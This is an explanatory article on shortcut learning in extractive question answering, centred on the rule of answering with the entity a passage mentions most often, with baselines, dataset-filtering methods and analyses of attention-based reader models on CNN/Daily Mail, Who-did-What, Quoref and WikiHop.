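# Shortcut learning in extractive question answering: the most-frequent-entity rule and how to detect it

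## What extractive question answering is and what counts as a shortcut

Extractive question answering is a natural language processing task in which a program receives a question and a passage of text and answers by selecting words from the passage. Researchers use the task mostly to test reading, because a program that can repeatedly select the right words has presumably worked out some of what the passage says. But many questions in the standard datasets can also be answered with surface rules, and one of the simplest is to name the person or place the passage mentions most often. A program that learned this rule in training would answer a fair number of questions correctly while understanding very little.

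### The task and its scores

Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) postulate in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. Datasets turn this idea into tasks for programs, and the tasks differ in the form of answer required. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) list four forms in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*: multiple choice, free-form text, spans and cloze answers. Extractive question answering covers the last two.

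A span is an unbroken stretch of words in the passage. The program writes nothing of its own. As Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Look at the First Sentence*, it predicts two positions, where the answer starts and where it ends, so it has only the words of the passage to score and can ignore the rest of the vocabulary. In the FastQA system of Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, the probability of a span that starts at word s and ends at word e is

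P(s, e) = P(s) × P(e | s),

and the system looks for the span with the highest product. Gardner and colleagues point out that this is still multiple choice in effect, with something like a hundred options, or many fewer if the system can tell which phrases are plausible candidates. For a "who" question on a passage that names two people, the options shrink to two, and a coin would be right half the time.

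A cloze question is a sentence with one item blanked out, which the reader must fill in from the passage. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, produced about a million of them from news articles that came with bullet-point summaries, by deleting one entity at a time from the bullet points. One reads "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the article supplies the name, Oisin Tymon. What comes out here is an entity, chosen from those in the passage. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, built a simple classifier that makes the choice explicit. It describes each candidate entity e by a list of features f(e) and learns weights θ such that the correct entity a outranks every other candidate:

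θ · f(a) > θ · f(e) for all e ≠ a.

Two of the features, which the system's designers chose by hand, are how often the entity occurs in the passage and where it first occurs. Nobody writes such a list for a neural network, so one has to find out by experiment whether it has learned to use frequency from its training data.

Much of the evidence on this comes from three datasets:

- CNN/Daily Mail is the collection of cloze questions on news articles that Hermann and colleagues made.
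- SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *SQuAD*, has 107,785 ordinary questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles, each with a span as its answer.
- Quoref, from Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Quoref*, has more than 24,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, intended to require coreference resolution, that is, working out which expressions ("Hippolyta", "her mother") refer to the same thing.

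Datasets differ in how many of their questions an entity-based rule could answer. Every CNN/Daily Mail answer is an entity. On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 32.6% of answers are proper names, including 12.9% that are names of people. The rest include dates, numbers and common noun phrases, which no rule about named people or places can supply. Quoref is closer to CNN/Daily Mail, since most of its answers are names of people.

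Extractive question answering is usually scored by exact match and F1, which both compare the program's answer with the gold answer, the one the dataset marks as correct. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the gold answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the predicted words that occur in the gold answer, and R is the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the prediction, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the gold answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the program returns "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. With the article dropped, P is 1 and R is 2/4, so F1 is about 0.67. If a question has several gold answers, the best match counts, and the dataset's F1 is the average over questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues put human performance on SQuAD's test set at 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, and most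 of the mismatches were like the monsoon example, where one answer includes inessential words that the other leaves out.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

Ho and colleagues define a shortcut as a statistical correlation in the data that lets a model perform well on a task without acquiring all the knowledge the task's designers intended. They call it a reasoning shortcut when the designers intended the task to require a step of reasoning.

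*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) gives a more formal definition. A model learns a task by finding features that each map inputs x to answers y in a way that fits the training data. A feature is spurious if it gets at least one valid pair (x, y) of the task wrong. The paper calls a model's reliance on such a feature "prediction bias".

The pair need not be in any dataset. A rule may be right on every training and test item and still be spurious, because somebody can write a fair question on which it fails. Mikula and colleagues therefore treat success on a second, differently collected dataset as necessary for a robust feature but not sufficient, since both datasets may lack the items that would expose a spurious one. Taken strictly, though, the definition is very broad. It also covers sensible human readers, who expect the main character of a story to be the answer to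 many questions about it and are sometimes wrong. A model should therefore be faulted for continuing to follow the cue when the text plainly contradicts it.

Applying the idea to a dataset requires a rule that a computer can run. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) write a rule for each shortcut they study and use it to split a dataset into items that the shortcut solves and items that it does not. They call the second group anti-shortcut examples. Researchers have documented at least the following shortcuts.

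| Shortcut | Rule | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer position | Answer from the first sentence | The answer comes later |
| Word matching | Answer from the sentence most similar to the question | Another sentence repeats more of the question's wording |
| Answer-type matching | Give the phrase of the type the question asks for (a person for "who", a time for "when") | The passage has two or more phrases of that type |
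| Closeness to question words | Give the candidate nearest to words from the question | A wrong candidate is nearer |
| Entity frequency | Give the named entity that the passage mentions most often | The question is about somebody less prominent |

All of these shortcuts are plausible. Ko and colleagues found that the answer is in the passage's first sentence for 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, found the answer in the sentence most similar to the question for 76.3% of SQuAD's development questions, although the passages average about five sentences. They also give an example of type matching, in which the question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" and the passage contains only one date, November 2014. Their baseline model gave that date both for the full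 question and for the word "When" alone.

Shortcuts that rely on closeness to question words usually also rely on answer type. In an example from Weissenborn and colleagues, the question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church, and the passage lists three buildings, each with its years in brackets. Matching the type alone leaves three candidates, and choosing the years next to "St. Kazimierz Church" identifies the answer.

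The entity-frequency rule dates from the release of CNN/Daily Mail, when Hermann and colleagues used it as a baseline. It picks the correct entity for about 30% of the CNN questions. They also tested a variant that skips any entity already named in the question, reasoning that a sentence seldom mentions the same entity twice. In *Who did What*, Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) filtered their own cloze dataset against the rule. The table is incomplete; Mikula and colleagues test seven features, including the length of the answer and its position relative to the subject of the question.

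### One passage, five rules

The differences are easier to see on a passage short enough to check by hand:

> Maria Lopez founded the clinic in 1990. Lopez hired two surgeons, and Lopez ran the wards herself. In 2003 the board replaced her with Daniel Cho.

The question is "Who headed the clinic after 2003?" and the gold answer is Daniel Cho.

Entity frequency gives Lopez, because the passage names her three times and Cho once. Counting pronouns ("herself", "her"), Lopez has five mentions. Answer position also gives Lopez, since she is the only person in the first sentence. Type matching does not give a single answer, because "who" calls for a person and the passage has two. Shinoda and colleagues would classify the item as an anti-shortcut example for that rule.

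Closeness to question words narrowly favours Lopez. Two words separate "Maria Lopez" from "clinic". Five separate "2003" from "Daniel Cho", and five also separate "2003" from the last "Lopez" in the preceding sentence.

Word matching does best, though not every version of it finds the right sentence. A rule that matches on the year picks the last sentence, which is correct. But "clinic" is also in the question, and it appears in the first sentence. Counting shared content words, as Sugawara and colleagues do, therefore gives a tie at one word each. Shinoda and colleagues use the longest run of words shared with the question, which here is "the clinic", so their version picks the first sentence. Whether an item counts as solvable by word matching can therefore depend on the definition used. Even when word matching finds the right sentence, a further rule has to choose the answer phrase from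 it.

Which entity is most frequent also depends on how mentions are counted. Lopez is the most frequent here with or without pronouns, but in a story that names its heroine once and then calls her "she" for a page, counting pronouns would change the result. So can counting "Maria Lopez" and "Lopez" as one entity. CNN/Daily Mail's preprocessing replaces such variants with a single marker. In Hermann and colleagues' example, "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" become the same marker while "his" and "he" are unchanged, so a count of markers there excludes those pronouns.

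### Frequency in the passage and frequency in training text

"Entity frequency" sometimes means the number of mentions in the whole text of a training dataset, rather than in a single passage. *KALA* (2022), a paper on adapting language models to particular domains, uses the term this way. In NewsQA, a question-answering dataset built on CNN stories, the entity CNN has about 20,000 mentions by this count, while more than 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 entities have just one. The entity mentioned most in a passage may not be the one a model saw most often in training. If a famous head of state took Daniel Cho's place in the example, the passage would still mention Lopez most, but the training text would almost certainly mention the head of state more often. A model could then give the right answer because the name was familiar.

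Hermann and colleagues anticipated this problem. Given the headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", a language model trained on the Daily Mail would fill in "cancer" without using the article. They therefore replaced every entity with an abstract marker and reshuffled the markers each time an item was loaded, so that a model could not use what it had learned about a marker from other items. Onishi and colleagues kept real names, so they had to guard against two frequency rules. One chooses the person mentioned most often in the passage, and the other chooses the last name that appears most often in a large newswire corpus.

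Frequency in training text can influence a model's answers even when there is no passage. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" at successive points in their training. Each question names both countries once, so the mention counts are equal, but in the training text China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. For OLMo-2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, training frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice at the earliest available checkpoint in 15 of 18 variants of the task. Those included eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller or lesser item, where the more frequent entity is usually wrong. Later in training, the order of the two names tended to become the best predictor,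 followed by the true values on the tasks the model learned.

This is a comparison task, so it does not show that the same thing happens when a passage is present. But it does suggest a problem with using real names in experiments on mention counts. An apparent preference for the most-mentioned entity may be a preference for the most familiar one, unless the experimenter balances how well known the names are or uses invented names or markers.

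### Why a correct answer is not enough

A program that answers "Daniel Cho" may have worked out that whoever replaced the head of the clinic in 2003 headed it afterwards. Or it may have searched for "2003" and returned the only name in that sentence, in which case it would still answer "Cho" if the sentence said the board had refused to replace her with him. The exact match score is 1 in both cases. For the question "Who founded the clinic?", it is even harder to tell from the answer whether the program used a shortcut, because frequency, position, word matching and closeness all lead to Lopez, the same answer a careful reader would give.

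Shortcuts can also answer questions written to test a particular skill. In *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question that asks for the first name of the person who wants to quit their job. The passage says that Frankie calls his employers to tell them he wants to quit the job. The question is meant to require linking "he" to Frankie, but a reader can instead match the words "wants to quit" to this sentence and pick the only person it names. Wu and colleagues conclude that a high score on Quoref need not reflect skill at coreference. Jia and Liang (2017) had already reached a similar conclusion about SQuAD accuracy and general language understanding in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*.

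Averaging over thousands of test questions usually does not solve this problem. The postulate of Gardner and colleagues concerns arbitrary questions, many of which a program that relied on shortcuts would fail. But test questions usually come from the same process as the training questions and share their regularities. For example, Ko and colleagues report that the first sentence contains the answer to 32% of SQuAD's training questions and 34% of its development questions.

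## How far simple rules and question-blind models get

The most direct way to find out how much a shortcut could help on a dataset is to apply it to every question, with no training. The resulting accuracy is the rule baseline. Hermann and colleagues did this on CNN/Daily Mail with the entity-frequency rule, which they call "maximum frequency", and with "exclusive frequency", the variant that skips entities named in the question. Both rules count entity markers but not pronouns.

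### Counting mentions in news articles

| Method | CNN test accuracy (%) | Daily Mail test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | about 4 | about 4 |
| Maximum frequency | 33.2 | 25.5 |
| Exclusive frequency | 39.3 | 32.8 |
| Frame-semantic model | 40.2 | 35.5 |
| Word distance | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| Attentive Reader (neural) | 63.0 | 69.0 |

The articles name about 25 entities on average, which gives the figure for random guessing. Counting mentions is six to eight times as accurate as that. It does nearly as well as the frame-semantic model, which parses the question and the article to find out who did what to whom. That model falls back on exclusive frequency when the parser finds no match. Compared with using the fallback alone, parsing added only 0.9 points on the CNN test set and lost 0.3 points on the validation set. Hermann and colleagues attribute this partly to the parser, which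 missed many relations.

Excluding entities that appear in the question helps because of how the questions were made. Suppose an article mostly about Lopez has the bullet point "Lopez sues Cho". Deleting one name at a time gives two questions, "X sues Cho" and "Lopez sues X". Maximum frequency answers Lopez both times and gets only the first right. Exclusive frequency also answers Lopez to the first question, but the second question contains Lopez, so it picks the next most-mentioned entity, which may well be Cho.

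The correct answer is often not the most frequent entity. In Hermann and colleagues' example passage about Jeremy Clarkson, the markers for Clarkson and the BBC each appear twice, while the marker for Oisin Tymon, the correct answer, appears once. The maximum frequency rule therefore produces a tie between two wrong entities. The exclusive frequency rule drops Clarkson because the question names him, and wrongly selects the BBC.

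Even when the most frequent entity is wrong, the right one is usually not far down the list:

| Answer is among the most-mentioned (%) | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 30.5 | 47.7 | 58.1 | 70.6 | 85.1 |
| Daily Mail | 25.6 | 42.4 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 85.5 |

The table probably describes the validation sets, because its top-1 shares equal the rule's validation scores, not its test scores. The answer is among the five most-mentioned entities about 70% of the time, so a system that considered only those entities would need another cue to choose among five candidates instead of 25.

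Chen and colleagues measured how much frequency adds when other cues are available. Their feature-based classifier got 67.1% on CNN's development questions, and 63.7% without the frequency feature. Accuracy fell further, to 60.5%, only when they removed the feature for an exact match between the words around the blank and the words around the entity. Frequency alone is right on 30% of questions. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, presumably because the classifier still had the entity's first position and its distance from the question words, which pick out many of the same entities.

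### Why the cue is there, and why markers do not remove it

CNN/Daily Mail questions come from summaries, and people who summarise a text tend to keep what the text repeats. Nenkova, Vanderwende and McKeown (2006), in *A Compositional Context Sensitive Multi-document Summarizer*, examined 30 sets of about ten news articles, each with four human summaries. Across the sets, 95% of the five most frequent content words appeared in at least one summary. Words that all four summarisers used occurred 31 times on average in the articles, compared with about twice for words that none of them used.

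Those figures are for words across several articles on the same story, where repetition is expected. Dunietz and Gillick (2014), in *A New Entity Salience Task with Millions of Training Examples*, looked at entities in single New York Times articles. About 14% of an article's entities appear in its summary. A classifier that used only mention counts, including pronouns and descriptions such as "president", identified these entities with an F1 of 54.1 (F1 combines the share of these entities it found with the share of its picks that were correct). Picking every entity in the first sentence scored 46.2.

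Journalists write more about the people a story concerns, and the bullet points concern the same people, so the cue is not really a mistake in how the dataset was made. But how often an entity is mentioned is only loosely related to how central it is. Dunietz and Gillick describe an article on a budget dispute that repeatedly mentions a federal emergency agency only because the agency hosted a speech. Zeldes and Lin (2025), in *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*, scored entities across 24 spoken and written genres by how many of five summaries mention them. Frequency and the spread of mentions through the text both mattered, but no single factor decided the score.

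Replacing names with markers doesn't prevent this. If an article names Clarkson seven times, his marker appears seven times, and reshuffling the marker numbers doesn't change that count. Hermann and colleagues argued that without names a system can answer only from the article, so scores on the dataset measure reading comprehension. They were right that this rules out answering from background knowledge, but a system can also answer from the article by counting markers.

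Entity markers make it easier to count an entity's mentions because they merge the variants of its name, but the merging can fail. In one article, the preprocessing gave "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" separate markers, so neither marker has her full number of mentions.

### Filtering a dataset against the rule

Onishi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in Who-did-What by not using summaries. They took the first sentence of a newswire article and deleted a person from it, along with any description, so all of "Apple founder Steve Jobs" would be removed. For the passage, they used a search engine to find a different article that mentioned the same person and was published within two weeks of the first. The answer choices are the people named in the passage but not in the question. They discarded questions with fewer than two or more than five choices.

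Choosing the most frequent person still gave 61% accuracy, against 32% for chance. This is probably partly because opening sentences, like summaries, name the main people in a story. The search may also have raised the accuracy, since the query included the deleted name and search engines tend to favour articles that repeat the query's words.

Onishi and colleagues removed questions until four simple rules scored close to chance. Onishi (2020) explains in *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* that machine learning systems easily learned such rules from these questions, which made the questions unsuitable for teaching or testing deeper reading.

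| Rule | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First person in the passage | 60 | 32 |
| Most frequent person in the passage | 61 | 33 |
| Likeliest name under a model of five-word sequences | 53 | 33 |
| Most frequent last name in the newswire corpus | 43 | 32 |
| Random guess | 32 | 32 |

Deleting every question that some rule solves would have been wasteful, and it would also have created a new shortcut, since the most frequent person would then always be wrong. The aim was to keep as many questions as possible while holding each rule to chance. Let C be a list of four zeros and ones that records which rules solve a question, so that there are 16 possible lists. T(C) is the set of questions with list C, and α(C), between 0 and 1, is the share of that set to keep. The problem is to choose the α(C) that

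maximise N = Σ α(C) |T(C)|, summing over all C,

subject to, for each rule i,

Σ α(C) |T(C)| ≤ k N, summing over the C in which rule i succeeds.

Here N is the number of questions kept and k is the accuracy of random guessing.

With one rule, the problem is easy to solve by hand. Suppose the most-frequent-person rule correctly answers 61 of 100 questions. All 39 questions it misses stay in the dataset, because they can only lower its accuracy. If x of the other 61 also stay, the rule's accuracy is x / (39 + x). Setting this to 0.32 gives x = 0.32 × 39 / 0.68, or about 18. The filtered dataset therefore has 57 questions, with 43 removed.

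Filtering against all four rules deleted 49.9% of the questions, not much more than filtering against one, because the rules often solve the same questions. Per 100 original questions, the four rules had 217 successes (61 + 60 + 53 + 43). The 50 remaining questions account for about 65 of these and the 50 deleted questions for about 152, so three of the four rules could solve a typical deleted question.

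The filter works only against the rules on its list. After filtering, a rule that picks the answer that makes the question most similar to a sentence in the passage still scored 47%, and a rule based on word distance scored 46%. Neural readers scored lower than they did on CNN, while two human annotators answered 84 of 100 sample questions correctly. The filter also constrains only each rule's overall score, so a rule at chance overall can still beat chance on a recognisable group of questions if it does worse than chance on the rest.

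### Datasets where the rule is weak

Choosing the most frequent candidate does not help on every dataset. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, built two datasets that require combining information from several documents. Each WikiHop question asks for a property of an item, such as the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, and comes with paragraphs from several Wikipedia articles and a list of candidates (Iran, India, Pakistan, Somalia and so on). Each MedHop question asks which drug interacts with a given drug and comes with research abstracts. The "max-mention" rule picks the candidate that the documents mention most often.

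| Test set | Max-mention (%) | Random (%) | Max-mention, masked (%) | Random, masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHop, full | 10.6 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| WikiHop, validated | 15.9 | 12.2 | 20.1 | 13.0 |
| MedHop, full | 9.5 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| MedHop, validated | 16.3 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 22.4 |

"Masked" means that random placeholders replace the candidates' names. The validated sets contain only questions for which human annotators confirmed that the answer follows from the documents.

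Welbl and colleagues conclude that mention frequency is no better than a random guess. That is fair for the full, unmasked test sets, but on WikiHop's validated questions the rule beats chance by 3.7 points, and by 7.1 points with masking. On MedHop it is below chance in every column. However, all the scores on the validated MedHop set are multiples of 1/49, which suggests it has only 49 questions, so 16.3% against 20.4% would be a difference of two questions. Even the best of these results is far below the one on CNN, where the rule got 33% and chance was 4%.

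The way the documents were chosen probably explains most of this. They include chains of text that lead to wrong candidates as well as to the right one, and in MedHop every candidate has the same number of chains. No candidate is the main subject of the documents the way Clarkson is the main subject of a news story.

In WikiHop, masking removes the advantage of answers that are common across the dataset. A rule that picks the candidate most often correct in training for that type of question gets 38.8% on the full test set. When placeholders replace the candidates, it gets 12.0%, about the same as chance. Masking does not lower the accuracy of max-mention, which counts mentions within a question's own documents.

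Another WikiHop cue did not require the question. If the article on London was among the documents, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom. A rule based on such pairings of documents and answers reached 74.6% before Welbl and colleagues filtered the data.

### Hiding the question from a trained model

A rule baseline can only test a shortcut that somebody has thought of, but a model trained without the question may find others. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) paired each passage and its answer with a randomly chosen question. For the opposite test, they kept the question and replaced the passage with random words, scattering the candidate answers among them. Dasigi and colleagues ran the passage-only test on Quoref with BERT, a language model pretrained on Wikipedia and books.

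| Dataset and score | Full input | Passage only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, accuracy (%) | 77.8 | 38.3 | 25.6 |
| Who-did-What, accuracy (%) | 67.0 | 52.2 | 41.8 |
| SQuAD, F1 | 79.1 | 14.8 | 4.0 |
| Quoref, F1 | 66.4 | 29.3 | not tested |

On CNN, the passage-only model beat maximum frequency by five points. It never saw the right question, so it could not have used exclusive frequency. It must have used something in the articles besides the raw count, and position is an obvious possibility.

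The Who-did-What result is more surprising, because the filter had cut the most-frequent-person rule's accuracy to 33%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model memorised facts about particular people, whose names the dataset leaves in place. The model may also have learned to avoid the person the rules agree on, though nobody seems to have tested this. The filter mostly deleted questions that several rules solved, so when the rules agree on a person, that person is less likely to be the answer than before filtering.

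Quoref gives the clearest link to entity frequency. Dasigi and colleagues found that passage-only BERT almost always predicted the most frequent entity in the passage. The model learned this rule because, without a question, it was the best guess available. This happened even though question writers could submit only questions that a BERT model trained on SQuAD got wrong.

Dasigi and colleagues argued that a large majority of the questions probably require coreference, because Wikipedia passages tend to be about one entity and naming that entity gets only 29.3 F1. They also present the passage-only scores, on a poster about the dataset, as showing the extent of its artifacts, meaning accidental cues.

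A low score from a model that cannot see the question is weaker evidence of careful dataset design than it looks, because the model has to give the same answer to every question on a passage. Quoref's test set has 2,537 questions on 477 paragraphs. If the questions on each paragraph all had different answers, the best possible exact match would be 477 / 2,537, or 18.8%. Without the question, BERT got 21.3%, which was possible only because some questions share an answer. A low score was therefore close to guaranteed, however easy the questions were. The same applies to SQuAD, where workers wrote about five questions per passage, so its 14.8 F1 is also weaker evidence than Kaushik and Lipton suggest.

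The low score shows that the most frequent entity is the wrong answer to most Quoref questions, but it does not rule out shortcuts that use part of the question. Dasigi and colleagues give the example of a paragraph that mentions only one city, Bristol, with the question "Which city was bombed?" The words "Which city" are enough to answer it. They judged that 22 of 100 sampled questions could be answered without resolving coreference. When Wu and colleagues had an annotator write new questions with fewer such cues, the scores of leading Quoref models dropped considerably.

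### What a model could learn and what it did learn

All of these scores describe datasets and don't show whether a particular model counts entities. The rule's 33.2% on CNN means that a model could get a third of the questions right by counting, so training might reward counting. The Attentive Reader's accuracy on the same questions was 63.0%. The two figures add up to 96.2%, which is less than 100%, so the model could have failed every question the rule solves, but it could also have solved them all.

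BERT named the most frequent entity when trained on passages without questions, but a normally trained model may not follow the same rule, because it can often do better by using the question, and training may lead it to do so. Finding out whether it follows the rule requires checking which questions it gets right and which entity it names when it is wrong.

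## Do trained models favour the entity mentioned most often?

Some neural models favour frequent entities by design, because their last step adds up evidence over every mention of a candidate. For models without that step, the evidence of a preference comes mostly from comparing the questions they answer correctly with those they get wrong. Most of these findings are consistent with a learned preference for frequent entities, but nearly all of them could have other explanations.

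### A reader that adds up mentions

Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, built a model for cloze questions whose answer is a single word or entity marker from the passage. A recurrent neural network reads the passage and produces a vector f(i) for each position i, which reflects the surrounding text as well as the word itself. A similar network turns the question into a vector g. The model then gives each position a weight, called attention,

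s(i) ∝ exp(f(i) · g),

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The score of a candidate w is the total attention on its mentions:

P(w) ∝ Σ s(i), summing over the positions i where w occurs.

Only occurrences of the word or marker itself count, so pronouns add nothing.

Suppose a passage names Lopez six times, with attention of 0.07 on each mention, and Cho once, with attention of 0.30. Lopez's total is 0.42, so the model answers Lopez, even though the mention of Cho gets over four times as much attention as any single mention of Lopez.

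A candidate's total attention is its number of mentions multiplied by the average attention per mention. If the model gave equal attention to every entity mention in a passage, it would follow the maximum frequency rule exactly. If it put nearly all its attention on one mention, the counts would hardly matter. The design therefore favours frequent entities, but how often that decides the answer depends on what the model learns in training.

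Adding up attention for each candidate separately avoids a problem with earlier reader models, which blended the vectors of all the words they attended to and then chose the candidate closest to the blend. Kadlec and colleagues give the example of a passage that reports a UFO in January and again in March, with a question about when somebody saw one. Both months fit equally well, but a blend of the two may be closest to February.

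Kadlec and colleagues acknowledge that the sum "inherently favours frequently occurring tokens", so they plotted accuracy against the answer's frequency rank. Accuracy on the news datasets was highest when the answer was the most frequent entity and dropped significantly as the answer became less frequent relative to the other candidates.

However, the model does much more than count. It answered 69.5% of the CNN test questions correctly, while always choosing the most frequent entity gets 33.2%. Even if the model got every question right that this rule does, it must also have got at least 54% of the remaining questions right (36.3 out of every 66.8).

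One of its errors shows how frequency can combine with another cue. The model chose an entity that the article names seven times over the correct one, which the article names three times. The correct entity would have needed more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as much attention per mention to be chosen. But Kadlec and colleagues think the word "film" probably misled the model. It occurs with six of the wrong entity's mentions and only one of the correct entity's. Both explanations may be right, since the attention from six partial matches can add up to more than the attention from one.

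### Why accuracy by frequency is hard to interpret

A model with no preference for frequent entities could also do worse on answers the article rarely mentions. An entity can be the tenth most frequent only in an article that names at least ten, and Kadlec and colleagues found that accuracy also falls as the number of candidates rises. A frequent entity also appears in more places, any of which might state the answer or repeat the question's wording. A model that usually reads well but sometimes has to guess would do best to guess a frequent entity, in which case it would be using the shortcut only as a fallback.

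The Children's Book Test avoids the first of these problems, because every question has ten candidates. Its passages are 20 consecutive sentences from a children's story, and the question is the next sentence with a word blanked out. Kadlec and colleagues report that the results by frequency look very similar on this test.

Cui, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension*, found a more complicated pattern on the same dataset. They compared the Attention Sum Reader with their own model, which also adds up attention over mentions but first learns which words of the question matter most. The correct answer was the most frequent candidate in 1,071 of the 2,500 test questions about named entities. Both models did well on these questions, but they also did fairly well when the answer ranked below seventh in frequency.

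Cui and colleagues suggest that the models tend to choose either very frequent or very rare candidates. Adding up attention cannot explain a preference for rare candidates, because the sum does not help them. Small samples may be part of the explanation, since the other nine ranks have only 1,429 questions between them, and probably few of those are in the lowest ranks.

A more direct test is to remove the mention count from a model that uses it as a feature. Doing this to Chen and colleagues' classifier lowered its accuracy on the CNN dataset by 3.4 points. Only removing the feature for matching word sequences lowered it more. Removing any other feature lowered it by between 0 and 1.7 points.

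This result also helps to separate frequency from position, which usually favour the same entity. Removing the entity's first position lowered the score by only 1.2 points. The classifier can apparently replace position with the count more easily than the count with position, so it uses frequency as more than a substitute for coming first. But this is weak evidence about neural networks, which do not receive the count as an input.

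### Readers that add without being told to

The Attentive Reader of Hermann and colleagues has no step that adds attention over mentions, and neither does the Stanford Reader, the usual name for the neural network that Chen and colleagues built alongside their classifier. Both combine the passage into one vector, o = Σ s(i) f(i). The Stanford Reader then chooses the candidate a whose learned vector e(a) gives the highest product e(a) · o.

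Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, argue that this comes to nearly the same thing as adding. The product can be rewritten as

e(a) · o = Σ s(i) [e(a) · f(i)], summing over all positions i.

If the term in brackets is a constant c wherever entity a occurs and zero elsewhere, the score is c times the total attention on a's mentions, which is the Attention Sum Reader's criterion. The design does not guarantee this pattern, so Wang and colleagues measured the term in a Stanford Reader trained on CNN. On the development set, it averaged 10.66 where the entity occurs and −0.57 elsewhere. Since the attention weights add up to 1, an entity with total attention A scores about 10.66A − 0.57(1 − A), or 11.23A − 0.57. This score increases with A, so the entity with the most total attention usually scores highest.

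The Stanford Reader had therefore learned to add up an entity's mentions. Its training data gave each entity a single marker, which makes mentions easy to recognise, so the model may not learn this as cleanly from ordinary names.

A blending reader with this structure and uniform attention should just count entity mentions. Hermann and colleagues built such a model, the Uniform Reader, to show how much attention contributes. It is an Attentive Reader with all the attention weights set equal. It got 39.4% on the CNN test set, where the exclusive frequency rule gets 39.3%. The similarity makes sense because the Uniform Reader still receives the question as a separate vector and could learn to avoid the entities named there.

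| Dataset | Uniform Reader (%) | Exclusive frequency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN validation | 39.0 | 36.6 |
| CNN test | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Daily Mail validation | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| Daily Mail test | 34.4 | 32.8 |

The match is only suggestive. On the other three sets, the Uniform Reader scores 1.6 to 2.4 points higher than the rule. On the large Daily Mail test set, 1.6 points is about 850 questions, too many to be chance, so the model must have learned something besides the rule. Two methods can also have the same accuracy while solving different questions, so one would need to compare their answers question by question.

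### The same readers on Who-did-What

Who-did-What offers another test, because its makers filtered it until choosing the most frequent person worked no better than chance. A model that relies on frequency should lose more accuracy there than one that does not. Onishi and colleagues ran four readers on it, including the Gated-Attention Reader, which Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2016) describe in *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*. This reader goes over the passage several times, adjusting each word's vector to the question, and then adds up attention over mentions as the Attention Sum Reader does.

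| Reader | Adds over mentions by design | Entities in Who-did-What | CNN (%) | Who-did-What (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive Reader | No | Markers | 63 | 53 | 10 |
| Stanford Reader | No | Markers | 73 | 64 | 9 |
| Attention Sum Reader | Yes | Real names | 70 | 57 | 13 |
| Gated-Attention Reader | Yes | Real names | 74 | 57 | 17 |

The two readers designed to add up scores across an entity's mentions lost more accuracy. Onishi and colleagues attribute this to the filter, since these readers explicitly use how often the answer occurs.

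The comparison is seriously flawed because, as the table's third column shows, Onishi and colleagues replaced names with markers for the first two readers but not for the other two. Wang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later ran the Stanford Reader on Who-did-What both ways, and it scored 64.5% with markers and 45.8% with real names. With real names, its drop from CNN is therefore about 27 points, much larger than the drop for either reader that adds by design. Markers help because they link different forms of a name, show where the candidates are and leave the model with far fewer entity vectors to learn.

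The Gated-Attention Reader's low score also had little to do with adding. Dhingra and colleagues' final version still adds in its last step, but it scored 68.0% with the same training set, up from 57%. They had changed how the model relates the question to each word, included information about spelling and started from better word vectors. Another feature, which marks the passage words that also occur in the question, raised the score to 71.2%.

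Training on less strictly filtered questions also did not hurt the readers that add up attention across an entity's mentions. Who-did-What has a larger "relaxed" training set in which simple rules work better. If these readers were especially prone to learning the frequency rule, training on this set should have made them worse on the fully filtered test questions. Instead, the Attention Sum Reader gained two points and the Gated-Attention Reader three, while the other two readers gained two and one. However, the relaxed set has 45% more questions, and the benefit of more data may have hidden some harm.

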